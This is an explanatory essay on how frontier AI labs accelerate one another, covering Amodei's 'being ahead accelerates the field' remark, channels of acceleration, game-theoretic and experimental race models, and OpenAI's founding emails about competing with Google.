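# How frontier AI labs describe their own part in speeding up the AI race

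## How one AI developer can speed up another

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time, compete for users, researchers and money. Many people inside and outside the labs worry that this competition leads them to build powerful systems faster than anyone can make them safe. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He was describing a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to move its rivals towards safer practices and has more influence over them when it is ahead, but being ahead also makes them go faster.

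The statement carries weight because the head of Anthropic made it in the same month that the company first sold shares to the public. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put the company's market value at more than $1.3 trillion and noted that its prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of AI. Investors were paying in part for a lead over competitors, and the head of the company was saying that the lead has a downside. The admission also weakens a common defence of AI companies, that the field would move at the same pace whatever any one company did.

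Amodei admits only the direction of the effect and does not estimate its size in months. The admission also partly serves Anthropic's interest, since it reminds readers that Anthropic is ahead, in an essay that goes on to propose rules for the whole industry. The critic Dave Karpf (2026) had already argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's earlier proposals for slowing AI all benefit Anthropic.

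### The main labs

OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, does its frontier work in its Superintelligence Labs unit. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. Fortune (2026) described xAI in February as a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. xAI's products now carry the SpaceXAI brand, according to it-daily's *Following the merger*. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, lets anyone download its models.

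Leading AI developers release new models in quick succession, and the gaps between them are small. One July newsletter, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reviewed new releases from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. In mid-November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models tied on one general capability index, and Astra trailed by three points on another.

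### Measuring a speed-up

The quantity at issue is counterfactual acceleration: how much earlier a capability arrives because a given lab acted than it would have arrived without that lab. As a sum,

acceleration = (arrival date without the lab) − (arrival date with the lab).

How much a lab speeds up AI development can differ from its lead over rivals, as an example with invented dates shows. Suppose that in January 2031 Lab L builds a model that can carry out a month-long software project without help, and that its only serious rival, R, builds one in May. Without L, R would have had nobody to chase and none of L's published methods to borrow, and would have taken until September. L therefore brought the capability forward by eight months. Four of those months are L's lead over R, and the other four are the time by which L sped up R.

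L can also slow R down, for example by hiring people and buying chips that R would otherwise have used. If R would have reached the capability in March 2031 without L, then L brought it forward by two months, half of L's lead. If R would have reached it in December 2030 without L, then L delayed it by a month, even though L reached it first.

Nobody can observe the world without L, so any figure for a real lab is a judgement. The figure also depends on whether "without L" means that L vanishes today or that it never existed, because a lab that vanished today would leave behind the rivals it had already spurred on. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a different answer for each case. It says that Amodei's early work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic "probably did significantly shorten timelines", meaning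 the time left before very capable AI arrives. It says that Anthropic's current research shortens them "at least a little", though not much, because other companies are now pushing in the same direction.

Outsiders can see when a lab launches a product, but an early launch speeds up later systems only if it changes what goes into developing them, such as how much money rivals invest or which methods they try. Launching a product three months early does not bring every later system forward by three months, because research might have continued at the same speed if the lab had held the product back.

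### Five channels

One lab can speed up another just by showing that something is possible. When rivals see a working system, they learn that the approach works, even if its maker publishes nothing about it, and they can stop spending on alternatives. The LessWrong essay suggests that ambition spreads similarly, with each additional lab that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, making the goal seem more real to other companies and countries.

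Competition can also push a lab to release a finished model sooner and with less testing, because holding it back costs money once a rival's product starts to draw users away. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Citing unnamed sources, Tom Warren of The Verge (2025) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* that pressure from competitors had led OpenAI to move up the release of GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later in December.

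OpenAI gave a different account. When it released GPT-5.2 on December 11, Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Both accounts could be right, since a rival's launch can shift a release date by a week or two without having caused the months of work behind the model. In that case, Google affected when GPT-5.2 was released much more than when OpenAI was able to build it.

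Methods spread through papers, shared code and people who change jobs. Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that Google had published almost all of its innovations, including the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and said, "Clearly that makes progress go faster." Secrecy limits this spread, and the LessWrong essay suggests that Anthropic probably gives away relatively little through its research.

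AI labs compete to hire the same researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Meta's new unit and for Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Karpf describes eight- or nine-figure pay for the most sought-after engineers. High pay draws new people into the field and moves know-how between companies, but a lab that loses staff may slow down for a while.

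When one lab shows that customers will pay, investors also become more willing to fund its competitors, and chipmakers have reason to build more capacity for all of them. The sums are large. Fortune reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, and Anthropic's share sale eleven months later brought in more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. In the short run, though, chip supply is limited, so one lab's order can delay another's.

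Hiring and buying chips are the most likely ways for L to slow R down, the reversed result in the invented example, because they can take people and chips that R would otherwise get. Publishing a method or demonstrating a capability takes nothing away from a rival.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about a lab's part in the race often slide between four different claims:

- The lab is racing. It moves faster than it otherwise would in order to catch its rivals or stay ahead of them.
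- The lab makes others race. Rivals go faster, or take more risk, because of what it does.
- The speed-up is harmful. The world would be better off if the capability came later.
- The lab's presence is harmful on balance. Counting everything it does, including its safety research and its influence on other companies and on law, the world would be better off without it.

None of these determines the next. A lab could race as hard as it can without changing its rivals' pace if they were already going as fast as their money and chips allowed. Google's publication of the transformer helped competitors whether or not Google was racing at the time. And a person can believe a lab's effect on speed is bad and still want the lab to exist because of the other things it does.

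That last position is close to Amodei's own. He accepts that a leader accelerates the field and wants the field to slow down, but he holds that Anthropic's record supports its strategy of reducing the overall risk from AI. He and his critics disagree most clearly about whether Anthropic is itself racing. Karpf writes that the company "is currently winning that AI race" and that Amodei's concern, though probably genuine, "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei says his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Evidence about motive would be relevant to this disagreement, but it would do little to show by how many months Anthropic has sped up or slowed down AI development.

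A lab can also do harm without speeding up AI development. The LessWrong essay distinguishes making timelines "shorter" from making them "worse". Because several companies were already racing, another entrant might not make AI arrive any sooner, but it could still make the race more hostile by convincing more firms and governments that they must win. According to the essay, this is more plausible than the claim that Anthropic shortens timelines.

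*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rivalry between powerful nations, similarly argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, so a country that speeds up for its own security may end up less secure. The paper disputes the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing tend to picture, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other side does. The argument applies to companies only as far as they watch and respond to one another in the same way, which the code red suggests they sometimes do.

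### Why speed matters for safety

Making AI safe takes time, people and computing power that a lab could spend on stronger models instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that a race would shorten the time available for safety research and draw resources away from it. A lab that arrives early also keeps much of the reward but bears only part of the added danger, and the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from this imbalance.

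Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how competition can become a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety effort because others do. One company reduces its testing to launch sooner and improve its market position. Its competitors do the same to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but spending less on safety than they would have liked.

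Drug companies also face strong competition, and Grey and Segerie ask why it rarely leads them to sacrifice safety for speed. Regulators demand extensive testing before a drug is sold, courts can impose heavy damages afterwards, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures, and their customers have trouble judging how safe a model is. If that explanation is right, the trade-off between speed and safety depends a good deal on the law and on how well buyers can judge safety, and one lab's lead would do less harm under stricter rules.

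How much a lost month matters also depends on what people would have done with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying closely, and thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, acceleration in 2022 displaced less safety research than the same acceleration would now. This makes early acceleration by labs look less harmful, but if the months gained then carried forward, they also brought the present, more dangerous stage closer and left governments less time to prepare.

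Faster progress also brings benefits sooner. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. A year's delay could be fatal for someone with such a disease, and any estimate of the harm from acceleration has to take these people into account.

Many supporters of a slower pace want those benefits too. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that almost everyone who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, a July 2026 appeal from employees of AI companies, wants better chatbots, doctors and science. He thinks most signers would accept progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents expect, which is already very fast by historical standards, but fear something much faster. Part of the dispute is therefore about how quickly AI will advance if nobody restrains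 it.

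## What race models and experiments predict

Researchers have built simplified races, some as theoretical models and some as experiments with paid volunteers, to see what changes when they add a competitor, hide information or raise the danger. This work can show when one developer's advance would push others to hurry or take more risk, and it yields predictions that people can check against what labs have done. It cannot be used to measure how many months sooner a real capability will arrive, or has arrived, because of OpenAI or Anthropic.

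### A race that rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a very simple version, which many later researchers have cited or built on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get there sooner by skimping on precautions. The race works as follows:

1. Each of n teams receives a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
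2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

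The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

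s = μ / (en).

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Here Δ is the leader's margin in capability over the second-placed team:

| What teams know | Safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (en) | 1 − μ / (en) |
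| Only their own | c / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's | Δ / e (leader) | 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] |

These formulas hold when μ is small. For larger values some teams choose complete safety, and the expressions for risk become longer.

Suppose two teams race with μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), and Team A has a capability of 0.8 while Team B has 0.5. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and A wins with a 50% chance of disaster. If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number, so A chooses 0.4 and wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

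If both know everything, A has to keep B from overtaking it. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and B could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2. B would do so, because it gets nothing from A's success. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. B could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so B has nothing to gain. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

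Averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ still at 1, the chances of disaster are:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, weak teams take the biggest risks, and they are less likely to win against many opponents. With μ = 5 (the importance of skill) and e = 0.5 (enmity), the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

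In the last row of formulas, where every lab can see the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on how far ahead it is. A follower that narrows the gap makes the leader less careful, even if the follower never wins.

The model does not include time, however. Teams choose once and a winner emerges, so it predicts how much risk the winner takes but not how much sooner the AI arrives. It also assumes that the race has a single endpoint. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model further assumes a disaster hits every firm equally.

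### Two kinds of standoff

Whether a lab can afford to hold back depends on what it expects to gain or lose by racing alone. Suppose two labs each choose between holding back and racing. Each cell below gives Lab A's payoff and then Lab B's, in invented units. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

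If lab B holds back, lab A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing the lab that races.

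Now suppose that racing is so dangerous that a lab would rather share a slow, safe path than win alone. This is a stag hunt, which takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one half. Two labs with identical payoffs could both hold back or both race, depending only on what each expects the other to do.

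Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. One condition is high trust, which corresponds to p. The other four correspond to the cells of the tables:

- large shared gains when both labs cooperate
- a small loss for a lab that cooperates alone
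- a small gain for a lab that exploits the other's restraint
- large shared losses when neither cooperates

If the lab that holds back alone got 0 in the stag hunt instead of 1, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. If the lab that races alone got 5 instead of 3, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

Askell and colleagues questioned whether being first is an advantage. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if the advantage of being first is small, companies face little pressure to cut corners. They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

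*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that shows how hard it is to tell whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis replied, "I think so," as a player in a stag hunt would. Amodei said that he would prefer such a pause but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. His preference fits both games, because players in either would rather all pause than all race. His worry about enforcement suggests that he thinks someone would cheat.

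### Races that unfold over time

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that push a technology forward, each of which can stop for good at any moment. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

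If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms find out too slowly, it becomes possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Both also race until disaster when trust is low, meaning each thinks it too likely that the other wouldn't stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster monitoring can even backfire at moderate levels of trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

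Real labs can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, therefore let two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows with its own progress at rate α and shrinks with its rival's progress at rate β. The danger of racing, boiled down to a single "effective hazard", then determines what can last:

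- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a slower pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both a race and a shared slower pace can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, the shared slower pace can last, but unconditional racing cannot.

Each boundary equals what a firm loses by slowing to the speed of safety research. When both firms slow, each gives up growth but avoids the damage from its rival's growth, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). When only one slows, it loses (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

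Between the boundaries, the firms are in something close to a stag hunt. In one worked example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 units of value if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it makes slowing down irrational for a firm that expects its rival not to do the same in response. If the rival would also slow down once it had caught up, slowing down would lead to lasting safety.

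On the slower path, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits for it unless safety research is too far behind. In that case the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races on. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because when firms keep new models to themselves for a while before deploying them, one that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle band, when the maximum hazard is low enough, restraint survives only if this delay is short.

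*Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowledge increases danger, but it models a different kind of knowledge. In that older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, and use this to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In the newer one, firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore intensify a race, while letting inspectors check whether a lab has slowed down could calm it.

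### How much each extra lab adds

Gan puts numbers on the race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Delay usually reduces the danger because safety research has longer to accumulate, and a lab keeps accepting delay until one more month no longer saves enough risk. For a racing lab, that stopping point is

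Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the total value that goes to the winner. If one rule bound all the labs and they chose it to maximise their joint payoff, the stopping point would be just r.

With three labs, r is 0.25% a month. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds 0.5%. The contest for the prize adds 7.5%. A racing lab therefore turns down any month of delay that would cut the accumulated hazard by less than about 8.3%, while labs under a common rule would accept one that cut it by 0.25%. The scenarios come out as follows:

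| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Comparing two labs with three in Gan's model gives something close to counterfactual acceleration. Adding a third lab shortens the takeoff by almost ten months, and adding a fourth shortens it by about three more. But Gan gives every lab its own computing power, so the model leaves out one of the main ways a real lab can slow its rivals, which is by taking chips they would otherwise have used.

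The 18 months and the 75% are also inputs. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that three racing labs would match them. The model's own contribution is the comparison with the other rows. The gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from both the contest and the labs' failure to count the harm they do to others. Because these two causes multiply each other, the share due to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%, that average drops to 44%, and the labs' failure to count the harm to others becomes the larger cause.

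One lab's restraint helps only a little. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound every lab. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the risk to 54%, but the labs also race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

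*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms in a different way. In its model, when the industry's fixed total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and both the pace and the risk go up. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from the arrival of AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

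This is a reason executives might warn about AI while building it, and might ask for regulation, without being hypocritical or selfless. A rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. The model also gives more reason for hope than Gan's does about a lab that acts alone. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analysed players who each push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold. In this model, adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more after that makes the players less reckless. The number of labs matters in all these models, but whether more labs raise or lower the danger depends on what the modeller assumes about resources, information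 and the form the danger takes.

### People in a simulated AI race

Equations show what perfectly calculating firms would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people through an online platform, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played the part of a company competing with one other. In every round both chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The choices also paid small amounts each round:

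| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices added to the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything. For someone who always played Unsafe, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

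Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who always chose Unsafe against an opponent who always chose Safe would expect about 109 units in the 10% group, 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group. Always choosing Unsafe against such an opponent would therefore be expected to earn less than always choosing Safe in the 60% and 90% groups, yet participants often chose Unsafe, even in the 90% group.

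The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 of a standard deviation). Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. People played Unsafe more often in the 10% group, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group later.

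The opponent's last move mattered more. In a basic statistical model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. In a fuller model, the ratio was a little under two for a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, by contrast, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play it again. The researchers chose all these analyses after seeing that their original predictions had failed.

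An experiment like this can show that people match a rival's visible risk-taking even when they have no career, investors or national pride at stake. It cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster at an AI lab could harm everyone. Companies also have boards, lawyers, regulators and months to think, which could weaken or strengthen the tendency to match a rival.

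Experts do worry about a real AI race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts rated the severity of harm from "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating among 24 risks. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if nobody took extra precautions, and below 10% if companies and governments took practical ones. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much less severe outcome. These figures are expert judgments, and nobody has measured how often races between AI developers end badly.

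### Predictions to check against real episodes

*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that less capable teams take more risk when each team knows only its own capability, and the experiment weakly supports this. This suggests that labs that are behind will cut safety before leaders do. One can test this by recording when each lab shortened its testing or loosened a safety promise, and where it stood in the race at the time. If a clear leader did so first, that would count against the prediction.

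Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finish line, the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. If a lab with a comfortable lead hurries anyway, the reason is probably something other than its nearest rival, such as its investors or its own ambitions.

If labs behave like the participants in the experiment, they will react more to what rivals do than to news about danger. They should cut back on safety most often in the weeks after a competitor's launch, and a worrying test result should change their behavior less. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) argue in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that competition between labs can delay the tests that would reveal dangerous abilities, so delays in testing are one place to look for such cuts.

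Gan predicts that the entry of a new lab should speed up the others, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A fair test of this prediction requires an entrant that is a serious contender and knowledge of what the other labs were planning before it arrived.

The models differ most on how rivals respond when one lab holds back. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down too. In Gan's example they slow down partly, and in the middle band of Fudenberg and Koh's model they may not slow down at all. The best available test comes from cases where a lab finished an AI model but chose not to release it. If rivals kept to their schedules, the lab gave up its lead for little gain in safety, unless it used the extra time for safety work.

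## OpenAI's founding as a counterweight to Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

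The exchange became public because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages that came out in court and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. The two opposing sides chose much of its contents, and it leaves out whatever the founders settled by phone. It still shows how the founders justified a new AI lab to one another before they had a public position to protect.

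### The argument and its premises

Founders of later labs have reasoned in much the same way as Altman did. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any one group does.
2. Google is likely to build it first, and nobody should trust Google to control it.
3. A new lab with better aims could get there first, or stay close enough to limit Google's power.
4. The new lab would not add so much danger of its own that it cancelled the benefit.
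5. Starting the new lab therefore improves the outcome.

Altman's email doesn't mention the danger that a new lab might add, though its conclusion depends on that danger. Altman took the arrival of AI as given, but even if nobody could stop it, competition with OpenAI could make it arrive sooner and leave the world less time to prepare.

Besides the lab, Sam Altman was planning a public letter about regulating AI, but he told Musk in June 2015 that the right plan was to get the lab going first and release the letter afterwards.

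The case against Google rested largely on Musk's impressions of the people in charge. He testified in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI existed because of that remark (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In February 2016 Musk wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The released emails contain no example of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, doing anything to earn this description.

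A more modest version of the premise depends on Google's dominance, not on anyone's character. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Musk telling the court that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Any company in that position would be hard to hold to account, but the same reasoning would apply to OpenAI if it ever took the lead.

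The founders planned to make their lab different. Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world. In November 2015 he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Whether OpenAI would be a better winner of the race than Google depended on how well such arrangements held up under competition.

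### Early effects on the competition

OpenAI was bidding against Google for researchers before it launched. On the morning of the launch, December 11, 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. Altman proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, later wrote that OpenAI had raised every founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and had asked the team to ignore all counteroffers. When Brockman asked in February 2016 how far to go in bidding for new recruits, Musk answered, "Let's go higher."

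These emails show that OpenAI paid more because of a rival. They are weaker evidence about DeepMind, since Altman was repeating something he had heard. Higher pay could also have slowed Google by drawing away its researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, had come from Google, and OpenAI was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best person at Google Brain, the company's other AI lab.

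OpenAI's published research was more likely to speed Google up. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles, and that DeepMind had acknowledged this in its papers. OpenAI's work had helped the company it was meant to counterbalance. This case doesn't show how much time DeepMind saved, because DeepMind could have used another method.

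Andrej Karpathy had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Musk's car company, Tesla. In January 2018 he warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" and helping its rival "for free". He argued that Google could copy any advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers.

An outside critic, whose name is redacted in the court documents, had raised a related objection two years earlier, telling Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, but added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." So OpenAI was open early on at least partly because openness helped it compete for staff.

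Brockman wrote in 2018 that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". This is the one hint that a rival responded to OpenAI with something other than speed. If Brockman was right, competition with OpenAI pushed DeepMind to look more cooperative, but this was a competitor's guess. Overall, the emails show that OpenAI believed it was in a race from its first day, but they contain little evidence that Google sped up as a result.

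### What it cost to keep up

To act as a counterweight to Google, OpenAI had to keep up with it, and by 2017 that had become expensive. Sutskever told Musk that July that OpenAI needed to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He also wanted it to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which went well beyond providing a check on Google. The urgency rested partly on forecasts that turned out to be far too early, such as his prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

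The founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted Google's leaders, but less than two years after the launch they had similar doubts about each other. They discussed a for-profit company that could raise the money, and fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted initial control. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, but objected that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator too "if you chose to". In the same email they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

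In December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that the lab needed "billions per year immediately". He put its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically. In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that was controlled by the nonprofit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI's lawyers said at the trial that the restructuring had been necessary to compete with DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

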